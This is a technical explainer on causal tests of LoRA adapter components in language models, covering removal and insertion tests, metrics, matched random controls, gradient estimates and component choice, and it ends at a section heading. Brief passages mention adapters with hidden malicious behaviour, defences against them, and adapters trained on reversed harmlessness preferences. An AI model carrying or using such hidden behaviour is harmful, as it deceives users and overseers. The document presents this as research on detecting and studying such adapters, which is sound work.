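# Testing the causal role of fine-tuned components by perturbing low-rank adapter weights

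## What is a low-rank adapter, and what does perturbing it test?

A low-rank adapter (LoRA, from "low-rank adaptation") is a small set of trained numbers that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's original numbers. Companies and researchers use adapters to fit a general model to a particular task, style or policy at a fraction of the usual cost. Because the adapter contains what the training changed, an experimenter can switch off part of it, run the model again on the same inputs and measure whether the new behaviour remains. Such tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its output.

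### Weights, modules and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for each token that could come next. To do this, it represents every token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and most of its computation consists of multiplying these vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers. Multiplying it by an input vector x gives an output vector Wx, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed. The vectors the model computes as it processes a text are called activations, and they depend on that text.

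Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets for the current one, and its value and output matrices determine what information is moved. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, where attention brings the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one token, and the MLP combines them into a feature for the bridge itself.

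Each module adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream begins as the vector for the token. After the last module, a final matrix converts the stream into one number per possible next token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because every module takes its input from the stream, changing one early matrix also changes the input of the modules after it, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting experiments on weights.

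Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and each new version needs as much storage as the original. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) considered this impractical for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and proposed a method that needs less storage.

### The LoRA equation

Hu's group froze the weight matrix W and trained two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it. The output of the adapted matrix is then

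y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

If the weight matrix W is d × d, then A is r × d and B is d × r, where r is the rank. Hu's group varied r between 1 and 64. The adapter in effect adds the weight update ΔW = (α/r)BA to W, where the constant α scales the adapter's contribution.

It helps to work through BAx from right to left. Multiplying x by A reduces d numbers to r numbers, each of which measures how strongly x points along one row of A. Multiplying by B turns those r numbers back into a vector of length d, by adding up the columns of B in the corresponding proportions. One column of B times its matching row of A is a rank-one term, and the whole update is the sum of r such terms:

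ΔWx = (α/r) [b₁(a₁·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)]

If d = 4,096 and r = 8, the frozen matrix W has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million. The adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, one for every 256 in W. ΔW has the same dimensions as W, but it can respond to at most eight independent directions of input and change the output along at most eight directions. The fraction of parameters trained across a whole model is similar or smaller, since most adapters leave some matrices unchanged. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, fitted rank-8 adapters to the four attention matrices in every layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, training 8,945,664 parameters, or 0.097% of the total.

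A change this small can substantially alter a model's behaviour. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter on 1,000 reasoning transcripts for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 64 layers. The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. At rank one, the adapter for each matrix consists of one row a and one column b, so its activity there is a single number per token, a·x. The whole adapter has 448 such numbers per token, 192 in the MLPs and 256 in attention.

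### Why the adapter suits causal tests

B contains only zeros at the start of training, so BA is zero and the model behaves as it did before. Any later effect of BA therefore comes from training. After training, a user can keep the two matrices separate or add BA to W and store the sum. Hu's group pointed out that subtracting BA from the sum recovers the original W. The subtraction can leave small rounding errors, though, so an experimenter who wants to switch the update off exactly can keep the matrices separate.

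Full fine-tuning also yields a difference between new and old weights, and one could perturb that too. But the difference runs through billions of weights and has no obvious parts beyond the model's own modules. A LoRA comes divided into matrices and rank-one terms, few enough to test one by one. (Some training runs also update other weights, such as the token embeddings. In that case switching off A and B does not restore the original model, and the experimenter has to restore those weights as well.)

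Another advantage of an adapter is that setting its update to zero returns a weight matrix to what it was before fine-tuning. Researchers usually ablate part of an ordinary model by overwriting its activations with zeros, which leaves the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. For the same reason, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) chose the base weights as their reference in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, which studies RankLLaMA-7B, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Reverting an attention matrix to its base weights measures what fine-tuning contributed there, whereas zeroing the matrix would measure the damage from losing it altogether.

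Even so, the adapter's effects are not separate inside a running model. Prasanth K equates the difference between the adapted and base models' residual streams with BAx, but this is too simple when several layers have adapters, because earlier updates change the input to later layers. In the rank-8 adapter, the average size of the difference grew from about 20 at layer 5 to about 345 at layer 38. The larger figure combines the adapter's effect at layer 38 with the effects carried forward from earlier layers.

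An experimenter also can't identify the most important updates by size alone, without perturbing them. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), a study of adapters that a network generates from video, removed one layer's update at a time. Removing some large updates in early layers barely changed the score, while removing later updates of similar or smaller size changed it more.

### Needed, enough, and what it computes

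*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes the general logic of a causal intervention, which is that a weight or neuron matters for a behaviour if perturbing it changes the behaviour. Measuring this requires a behavioural score, m, which is a single number such as the share of questions answered correctly. The experimenter uses the same inputs to run two versions of the model that differ only in the component under test, then subtracts one value of m from the other. The experimenter can remove, insert, rescale or replace the component, but the form of the comparison stays the same, and the result applies only to the inputs used and the score chosen.

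A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Those are the definitions in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability for AI safety. For adapters, a removal test addresses necessity: leave the full adapter on, switch off one component c, and compute

m(adapted model) − m(adapted model without c)

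An insertion test addresses sufficiency: start from the base model, add c alone, and compute

m(base model with c) − m(base model)

Results are rarely all or nothing, so it makes sense to compare both with the adapter's total effect. Perlman and colleagues used NDCG as m, a measure of ranking quality that reaches 1 when the relevant document comes first. The base model scored 0.199 and the adapted model 0.911, leaving a gap of 0.712 for the components to account for.

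Removal and insertion tests can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates, and their example also applies to adapters. Suppose a behaviour appears only if an update in layer 10 and another in layer 20 are both present (an AND gate). Removing either one abolishes the behaviour, so both look necessary, but inserting either one alone does nothing. Now suppose either update alone can produce the behaviour (an OR gate). Inserting either one produces the behaviour, but removing one has no effect because the other still produces it. An experimenter who ran only removal tests would conclude that neither matters.

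Calling a group of updates "enough" also requires saying which other updates were active. In what Perlman's team call keep tests, one group of attention matrices keeps its updates and all other attention matrices revert to base weights. The MLP updates stayed on throughout. Passing therefore shows that a group is enough when the MLP in every layer is fine-tuned, which is a weaker result than being enough when added to the untouched base model.

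Neither test settles what a component computes. Ward's team zeroed the 448 parts of their adapter one at a time and found that parts in the middle and late layers changed the output most. They also had another language model label each part by the text on which it was most active, and some labels were specific, such as the word "Wait" or the numbering of positions in a molecule. But the labels only describe when a part is active. When the team tried to steer the model by pushing its activations along the adapter's directions, they needed more than 50 times the normal magnitude for a noticeable effect, and they call the results inconclusive. Perlman's group found that the windows of layers where the updates helped ranking most were also those where fine-tuning had most increased attention to rare words (a rank correlation of 0.92 in the keep tests), but they describe this account as correlational.

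Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that the field often conflates these questions. In a pilot study they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They argue that an intervention that changes how often a model refuses requests supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but does not show that the experimenter has found the refusal mechanism. They are also stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda about necessity. They treat it as a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, which they think requires a model of what is held fixed. This seems less of an obstacle for adapters, because one can run the same prompt with and without the component and compare the outputs directly if there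 is no random sampling. Their point about uniqueness is harder to address, since another component might have had the same effect.

### Activation patching

Most causal experiments on language models change activations rather than weights. Activation patching replaces a module's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on each prompt, then reruns the target prompt while overwriting the activation at one layer and token position with the one from the source run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to cause the shift in this context. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into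 one that does not (denoising) tests sufficiency, and copying in the opposite direction (noising) tests necessity. Patching varies the input that an activation comes from, whereas an adapter test keeps the input fixed and changes the weights.

### Choosing the score

Task accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right, is the easiest score to interpret but one of the least sensitive. A component may raise the probability of the right answer on every question without correcting any wrong answers, in which case accuracy doesn't change. Perlman's group had a similar problem when they reverted single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module). The document ranking often stayed the same, so they added a continuous measure, the average gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents.

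Token probability is a finer measure. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), which studies adapters on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, ablates a component and measures how much the probability of the adapted model's top-ranked token changes. The study uses the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't distinguish components that promoted the token from those that suppressed it. The size of the change also depends on the token's starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. But if the base model strongly favours the wrong answer, inserting a component that merely damages the model will bring the two logits closer together and look like a partial success.

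Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. If P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that two versions of the model give to token t, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and P gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives each 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters and a paper should state it. Ward and colleagues ranked their components by KL divergence from the full adapter. This measure requires no list of correct answers and picks up any change, including unimportant ones, but it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. To test that, they switched off all the MLP updates together, then all the attention updates, and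 measured benchmark accuracy.

Some behaviours, such as flattery or harmful advice, have no single correct token. For these, experimenters usually let the model write full answers and have a second language model, the judge, rate them against written instructions. The score m is the average rating, or the share of answers past some threshold. This score comes closest to measuring the behaviour people care about, but it also depends on the judge, its instructions and the random sampling of the answers.

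The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says that any patching result assumes, among other things, that the metric reflects the property of interest. In an example from *From LoRA to Language* (2026), the model with the full adapter won 90% of 60 test games and followed the rule the adapter had been trained on in 90%. With only the MLP updates left on, both figures were 92%. With only the attention updates on, the model still won 77% of the games but followed the rule in 7%, so someone who measured only wins would have credited the attention updates with most of the adapter's effect.

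## How is an adapter perturbed, and what should it be compared with?

A LoRA adds its update to the frozen weights, so one equation describes most of the ways to perturb it. Give each adapter component c a factor λ_c and write the perturbed weights as

W(λ) = W + Σ_c λ_c ΔW_c

Here ΔW_c is the component's share of the weight update, including the constant α/r. Each component adds only to its own matrix. Setting every factor to 0 gives the base model, with score m(0), and setting every factor to 1 gives the adapted model, with score m(1).

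### The perturbations

| Perturbation | Change to the equation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | λ_c = 0, all others 1 | Does the adapted model need c? |
| Insertion | λ_c = 1, all others 0 | Is c enough in the base model? |
| Scaling | λ_c takes a range of values | How does the behaviour vary with the strength of c? |
| Sign reversal | λ_c = −1 | Does the opposite weight change produce the opposite behaviour? |
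| Projection | ΔW_c becomes ΔW_c(I − VVᵀ) or (I − UUᵀ)ΔW_c | Does c work through particular input or output directions? |
| Noise | ΔW_c becomes ΔW_c + E, with E random | How exact do the values in c have to be? |
| Swap | ΔW_c becomes the same component of another adapter | Does the behaviour depend on what this adapter learned at c? |

Insertion doesn't require an adapter. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, so the difference between the two models' weights serves as ΔW_c. They divide the change in score by m(1) − m(0) to get the share of the gap that the component closes on its own.

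Scaling the whole adapter by λ gives W + λΔW, which equals (1 − λ)W + λ(W + ΔW), so values of λ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the base and adapted weights. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, point out that WiSE-FT, an older method for making fine-tuned models more robust, does the same thing to a LoRA update.

Sign reversal moves the weights twice as far from the adapted model as removal does. If m changed linearly with λ_c, the reversed component would have exactly the opposite effect on the base model, but the relationship need not be linear. In image editing, for example, *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) found that using one signed direction to switch lamps both on and off made the reverse edit worse.

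For a projection, the experimenter picks a few mutually perpendicular unit vectors and stores them as the columns of V (for inputs) or U (for outputs). The matrix ΔW_c(I − VVᵀ) maps any part of the input that lies along the columns of V to zero. The directions often come from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The input directions vᵢ are mutually perpendicular, as are the output directions uᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of term i. Projecting out vᵢ deletes term i and leaves the others unchanged, so it is a removal test with the singular terms as components.

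How an experimenter removes part of an adapter can matter as much as which part they remove. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split the output of each adapted matrix's update into its average over inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, subtracting the average at every token left 61% of the adapter's gain, while two other ways of removing the average left 84% and 75%. λ can also depend on the token. On six of the tasks, the adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was switched on only while the model read the input, but 12% when it was on only for the answer.

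Noise can be added to A alone, which disturbs what the component reads from its input, or to B alone, which disturbs what it writes to its output. Swaps need care because a component from another adapter was trained alongside different components and may fail in its new place for that reason alone.

### A removal test, step by step

1. Load the base model with the adapter unmerged, so that A and B remain separate from W. Turn off dropout, the random omission of values that some training runs use.
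2. Fix the prompts, the score and the decoding settings. If the model samples its answers, fix the random seeds too.
3. Measure m with the whole adapter on and with the whole adapter off.
4. Save a copy of the B matrices that belong to the component.
5. Set those B matrices to zero. The product BA is then zero whatever A contains. For a single rank-one term, zero one column of B.
6. Run the same prompts and record the score for each prompt as well as the average.
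7. Copy the saved matrices back and confirm that the model again gives its original score.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for the next component.

Step 3 also provides two checks on the code. With every λ at 0, the logits should match those of a base model loaded without any adapter. A mismatch means that something besides the adapter changed, such as retrained token embeddings. With every λ at 1, the logits should match those of the adapted model as distributed. This check catches mistakes such as a missing factor of α/r.

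Two versions of a model cannot be expected to match exactly when they add numbers in a different order. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, split weight matrices into a frozen part and a low-rank part. The recombined model's logits differed from the original's by less than 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and by up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) describes a similar check, which required a weight change to have the same effect, to within 1%, whether it was made through the adapter or added directly to the base weights. All 81 settings passed.

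Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) followed nearly this procedure on Qwen3-8B in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. Their adapters turn the model into an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations. Each oracle had been trained on the activations of a model that kept a secret word, such as "leaf", and had become worse at naming that word. They zeroed the B matrices in six layers at a time, restored them after each measurement, and recorded the average probability of the secret word over 20 sets of activations. They also ran the intact adapter and a version with the adapter switched off in all 36 layers.

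Removing the updates in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0 in all five oracles. Removing those in layers 0 to 5 reduced it to roughly zero. Removing all the updates did the same, because the base model never learned to read activations. A low score after removal can therefore mean that the oracle can no longer answer at all. The updates in layers 0 to 5 can't be reading the activations directly, because the activations enter the oracle at layer 18. These updates more likely help the oracle handle the question or the form of the answer.

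The increase from removing layers 18 to 23 is harder to explain as damage, since damage would usually make an oracle worse. But Bersia and Gaintseva report no random-update control, and in this experiment they tested each oracle only on its own secret word. Removing the same layers might also have raised the probability of words the oracle could already read, in which case the effect would have little to do with the blind spot.

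### Adapters that rescale the base weights

Some relatives of LoRA don't fit the additive equation. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a study of defences against adapters with hidden malicious behaviour, includes DoRA, which splits the pretrained weights into a magnitude and a direction, applies LoRA to the direction only, and learns the magnitude separately. Each column w of the weight matrix becomes

w′ = g(w + Δw)/‖w + Δw‖

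where the double bars mean length and g is the learned magnitude. Take a column w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and suppose that training has set g to 6. Setting B to zero makes Δw zero but leaves w′ = (3.6, 4.8), so the model fails the λ = 0 check until the experimenter also puts g back to 5.

Restoring g doesn't solve the problem for single components. Removing one rank-one term changes the length in the denominator, which rescales the base weights and every other term in the column, so the measured effect includes those changes too. An experimenter can still subtract W from the final weights and treat the whole difference as one component, as Sun's group does with fully fine-tuned models, but that difference is no longer the sum of the adapter's rank-one terms.

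### Estimating effects with gradients

Testing components one at a time takes a lot of compute when there are many of them. Sun and colleagues could test every attention head directly, but they considered this impractical for every MLP neuron, so they used gradients to screen the neurons instead.

The gradient ∇_W m is a matrix of the same dimensions as W. Each entry gives the rate at which m changes as the corresponding weight increases. Increasing λ_c slightly moves all the weights in the direction ΔW_c, so the rate of change of m is

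∂m/∂λ_c = ⟨ΔW_c, ∇_W m⟩ = Σᵢⱼ (ΔW_c)ᵢⱼ (∂m/∂Wᵢⱼ)

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this number for every component at once. It estimates the effect of inserting c when evaluated at the base model, which is how Sun's group uses it, and the effect of removing c when evaluated at the adapted model. Both estimates assume that m changes linearly with λ_c between 0 and 1, so it is sensible to retest the highest-ranked components exactly, as Sun's group does.

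This method needs a score that varies smoothly with the weights, such as a logit difference, rather than accuracy or a judge's ratings. KL divergence from the adapted model, which Ward and colleagues used to rank their components, is smooth but has its minimum at the adapted model. Its gradient there is zero, so the method would assign every component an effect of zero.

Taking the gradient with respect to W is also important. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that gradients with respect to A and B depend on how the product BA is split into its two factors, which is arbitrary. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, but it halves the gradient for B and doubles the gradient for A. Ranking components by those gradients could therefore give different orders for two models that compute the same function.

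A gradient at one point misses any curvature on the way. To account for it, scale all the components together by a factor t, from 0 to 1, and average each component's gradient estimate along the path:

E_c = ∫₀¹ ⟨ΔW_c, ∇_W m(W + tΔW)⟩ dt

These effects add up to the total effect of the adapter. By the chain rule, the rate at which m changes with t is the sum of the inner products for all components, so

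Σ_c E_c = ∫₀¹ (dm/dt) dt = m(1) − m(0)

In practice, one averages the gradients at, say, 20 evenly spaced values of t. If the effects don't add up to m(1) − m(0), the path needs more points.

Integrated effects can add up to the correct total without showing how the components work together. For the AND gate described earlier, with score m = λ₁λ₂, the gradient estimates are both 0 at the base model and both 1 at the adapted model, where they add up to twice the true total. Along the path, each component's gradient equals t, so integrating gives each an effect of ½. An OR gate, with m = λ₁ + λ₂ − λ₁λ₂, also gives ½ to each. The integral divides the total fairly in both cases, but removal and insertion tests are still needed to tell the two gates apart.

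### Random updates of the same size

If removing a component c lowers accuracy by ten points, the experimenter needs to know what an arbitrary change of the same size would do, because almost any large enough change to a network's weights lowers accuracy. A matched random control tests this. For an insertion test, the control adds a random matrix R to the base model in place of ΔW_c. Removing c from the adapted model is the same as adding −ΔW_c, so the control for a removal test adds R to the adapted model with c still on.

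The simplest measure of an update's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. But two updates with the same norm can differ greatly in how they spread it across directions. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) examined rank-16 adapters in an image model for tissue samples and found that two singular values accounted for at least 90% of the squared norm in the median module. A random update built from two matrices of independent random numbers would spread its norm much more evenly over all 16 directions. To match the singular values as well, one can decompose ΔW_c as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, then keep Σ and replace U and V with random sets of perpendicular unit vectors.

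Shihab and colleagues used such controls when they edited the base weights of four open models. They deleted the largest 1% of singular terms in selected layers and compared the damage with that from five random changes with the same singular values. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 79.1% to 55.6% after the deletion, but only to 77.8% in the random control. Across the four models and five reasoning benchmarks, the deletion did more damage than the average random change in all 20 combinations. Eighteen of these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so the size of the change alone can't explain the results.

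Another option is to shuffle the entries of the weight change. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) did this to a weight change for spatial reasoning that had been written directly into a model, and accuracy returned to the base level. Shuffling preserves the norm and every value but destroys the low rank. A shuffled LoRA update usually spreads over hundreds or thousands of directions, so it is a poorer match for an adapter than a random update with the same singular values.

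### Matching the size of the output

Even a random update with the right singular values may be too weak a control, because it is drawn without regard to the inputs the model receives. *LoRAtorio* (2025) notes that an adapter responds only to the part of its input that lies along the rows of A. Training tends to turn those rows towards real inputs because, for a single token with input x, each row of the gradient for A is a multiple of x (*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, 2026). Each training step therefore adds something close to a mixture of real inputs to A.

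In a space with thousands of dimensions, a trained row that is only slightly aligned with its input x responds much more strongly than a random row of the same length. If x has 4,096 entries, the squared cosine between x and a random direction averages 1/4,096. A trained row with a cosine of 0.1 has a squared cosine of 1/100, about 41 times as much, so its response a·x is typically about six times as large. An experimenter who matched only the norm would therefore be comparing a strong perturbation with a weak one.

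This happens to varying degrees in practice. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) trained adapters on a model with 7 billion weights and measured how much of the input's squared size the rows of A captured, after correcting for the rows' length. In most groups of modules the rows captured more than at random initialisation, but in one layer in the MLPs they captured less. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) argues that A behaves more like a random projection than a store of learned knowledge, although its derivation assumes that A stays frozen. Some adapters, including LoRI-D, a variant that *LoRA-Patch* tested, freeze A at its random starting values, so a random control is no worse aligned with the inputs than the adapter is.

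It is safer to match the size of the output ΔWx directly. Run the chosen inputs through the model, compute the average of ‖ΔW_c x‖² and of ‖Rx‖², and multiply R by

k = √(average ‖ΔW_c x‖² / average ‖Rx‖²)

Tian and colleagues show how much the choice of matched control can change a conclusion. Their method, LoRA-Norm, keeps a trained adapter's singular directions but makes their strengths more equal. Across 18 rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it improved the average score on the adapter's target task by 4.09 percentage points. But it also weakened the adapters, reducing their average squared output to about a tenth of its original value. They tested whether this weakening alone could explain the gain by multiplying each matrix's original update by a constant chosen for that matrix.

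LoRA-Norm still scored 1.44 points higher than plain scaling when the scaling constants matched its Frobenius norms (95% interval 0.35 to 2.44), but the median squared output of the scaled updates was 2.88 times that of LoRA-Norm. When the constants matched the squared output instead, LoRA-Norm scored 0.62 points lower than plain scaling (interval −1.64 to 0.25). For the target task, most of the apparent benefit of equalising the directions' strengths could therefore have come from making the adapter weaker.

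A poorly aligned random update needs a large multiplier to match the average output, so it may do more damage than the real component on inputs outside the sample used for matching. One way to avoid this is to multiply ΔW_c on the left by a random rotation matrix Q. This changes the output directions but preserves the singular values and, for every input x, the length of ΔW_c x. The rotated update still responds to the inputs that the trained A picks out, so this control tests whether the component's output directions matter, but not whether its input directions do.

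Random controls are also useful for measurements that involve no removal or insertion. Across 17 tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that trained adapters changed the model's activations in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the mean change. Adapters with random weights reached 0.84, so most of this agreement does not require training. The trained and random adapters differed much more clearly in the direction of their average change. Gröger and colleagues separately trained a constant vector for each layer to do the same tasks, and the trained LoRA's average change had a cosine of 0.64 with that vector, compared with 0.06 for the random adapters.

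### Trained controls and unrelated tasks

Comparing a component with a random update can show that training matters, but not that the component contains the behaviour in question, because fine-tuning on any data teaches a model something about the format, length and style of answers. A stricter control is the same component from an adapter trained in the same way on harmless data.

*Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system that generates a new low-rank update for every input. Replacing an input's own update with a random one gave only marginal gains over the unmodified model. An update made for another task did better, one made for a different input of the same task did better still, and the input's own update did best. An experimenter with only the random control would have credited the matched update with all of the improvement,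 even though an update for another task produced part of it.

The control adapter should differ from the tested one in as few ways as possible. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) trained one group of adapters on reversed harmlessness preferences and another on reversed helpfulness preferences, with the same training settings, so differences between those groups must come from the data or from chance. The study also has ten benign adapters with varied seeds, but these learned by imitating good answers rather than comparing pairs of answers, so a difference between them and the harmful adapters could reflect the training method.

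An adapter trained on shuffled targets is an even closer comparison. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an adapter trained to make Gemma 3 4B state how confident it is in its answers. The control adapter was trained with the same settings and the same confidence values, but the values were randomly reassigned among the questions. It could learn to give a number in the right format, but not which questions should get a high number.

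Testing unrelated tasks helps separate a specific effect from general damage. If removing a component halves flattery but also halves accuracy in arithmetic, the component probably does something much broader than flattery. Shihab and colleagues found that one of their edits barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but lowered its score from 73.6 to 61.8 on a test of tracking who or what a long text refers to. Scores for following instructions and for common sense fell by 3.5 and 1.9 points. They therefore reject the description "reasoning-only", and could have missed the wider damage if they had tested fewer unrelated tasks.

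### Seeds and confidence intervals

Chance variation in an adapter test comes from the prompts, the sampling of answers, the random controls and the training run that produced the adapter. Repeating one of these doesn't measure the variation from the others. For example, Bersia and Gaintseva used 20 sets of activations per measurement, but these can't show whether an oracle trained with another seed would have its blind spot in the same layers.

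Results can vary considerably with the training seed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for recognising unsafe prompts, using the same 15 seeds for both. The spread across seeds differed fivefold between the two methods. When the top and bottom fifth of the seeds were excluded from the averages, 76% to 95% of each gap between the methods remained, so a few bad runs couldn't account for the gaps.

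The number of random controls limits how strong a conclusion they can support. A component with no special effect will still beat all five of five random updates one time in six, and all 64 of 64 one time in 65. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* used 64 random directions per setting. Shihab's group used five random updates and treated them as fixed, so their confidence intervals describe variation between test questions but not between random updates.

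A paired bootstrap is a simple way to compute an interval. It starts with the difference in score between the two versions of the model on each prompt. One then resamples the prompts with replacement and averages their differences, repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval. Pairing usually narrows it, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. But in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the two methods' results were negatively correlated across seeds, so pairing widened the interval. To generalise to new training runs, one has to resample adapters instead of prompts. Tian and colleagues did this with their 18 adapters, keeping the edited and unedited versions of each adapter together.

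## Which parts of an adapter can be tested separately?

Before running any of these tests, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a component. Smaller components locate a behaviour more precisely than large ones, such as blocks of layers, but they take longer to test and depend more on one another. The rank-one terms also aren't well defined unless the adapter has rank 1.

### From layer ranges to single neurons

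In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. Some of these adapters cover seven matrices in every layer: the query, key, value and output matrices in attention, and the gate, up and down matrices in the MLP. The gate and up matrices together compute the activations of the MLP's neurons, and the down matrix turns those activations into a vector for the residual stream. An experimenter could divide such an adapter in the following ways.

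| Component | Number | What to set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 26 | B in all seven matrices |
| Matrix | 182 | B in that matrix |
| Attention head | 208 | 256 rows of B in the query matrix and 256 columns of A in the output matrix |
| MLP neuron | 239,616 | One row of B in the gate and up matrices and one column of A in the down matrix |
| Rank-one term | 11,648 | One column of B |

Testing several layers together takes few runs and can reveal redundant updates, as in the OR gate described earlier. But the boundaries between groups of layers are arbitrary. If the two updates were in layers 10 and 12, a boundary at layer 11 would put them in different groups, and testing each group separately would miss both.

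Testing one layer at a time avoids having to choose boundaries, but it misses such backups. It also doesn't show which module in the layer matters. The attention update changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so removing the whole layer's update mixes each module's direct effect with the attention update's effect on the MLP.

A single matrix has a well-defined update, ΔW, but matrices work in pairs. The attention score between two tokens with vectors x and x′ depends on the dot product of a query and a key. Once both matrices have updates, that product is

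(W_Q x)·(W_K x′) + (ΔW_Q x)·(W_K x′) + (W_Q x)·(ΔW_K x′) + (ΔW_Q x)·(ΔW_K x′)

Inserting the query update alone adds only (ΔW_Q x)·(W_K x′) to the query-key dot product. Removing it from the full adapter deletes that term and also (ΔW_Q x)·(ΔW_K x′), which depends on both updates. The two tests can therefore give different estimates of the query update's effect, even when no other layer is involved. The value and output matrices have a similar joint term because the model multiplies one by the other.

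Pairing also means that the size of an update in one matrix has no fixed meaning. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that multiplying a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c leaves every prediction unchanged. Some compression methods rescale paired matrices in a similar way. If a merged model were rescaled with c = 1.1, subtracting the base query matrix would give 0.1W_Q + 1.1ΔW_Q, so the supposed update would include a tenth of the base weights. Rescaling can also change which heads have the largest gradients, so removing heads is a more reliable way to rank them. In 66 tests on attention layers, a median of only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling, while ranking heads by the effect of removing them picked the same three every time.

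A head's part of the query update is (α/r)B_hA, where B_h is the block of rows in B that belongs to that head. This product is a block of rows in ΔW, so it is the same however the adapter splits ΔW into B and A. But all the heads in a matrix share the same A, so editing A to change one head changes the others too.

In many recent models, several query heads share keys and values. Gemma-2-2B has eight query heads per layer but only four key heads and four value heads. Removing the update to one key head therefore changes where two query heads attend. One solution is to test the two query heads and their shared key and value heads as a group. Another is to give each query head its own copy of the shared matrices and revert one copy. This isolates the head but creates a model that fine-tuning could not have produced, because the two heads share the same matrices during training.

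Neurons don't share weights in this way, and the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, so a neuron is a natural unit to test. But because there are almost 240,000 of them, an experimenter needs the kind of gradient screening that Sun and colleagues used.

### Why rank-one terms are not unique

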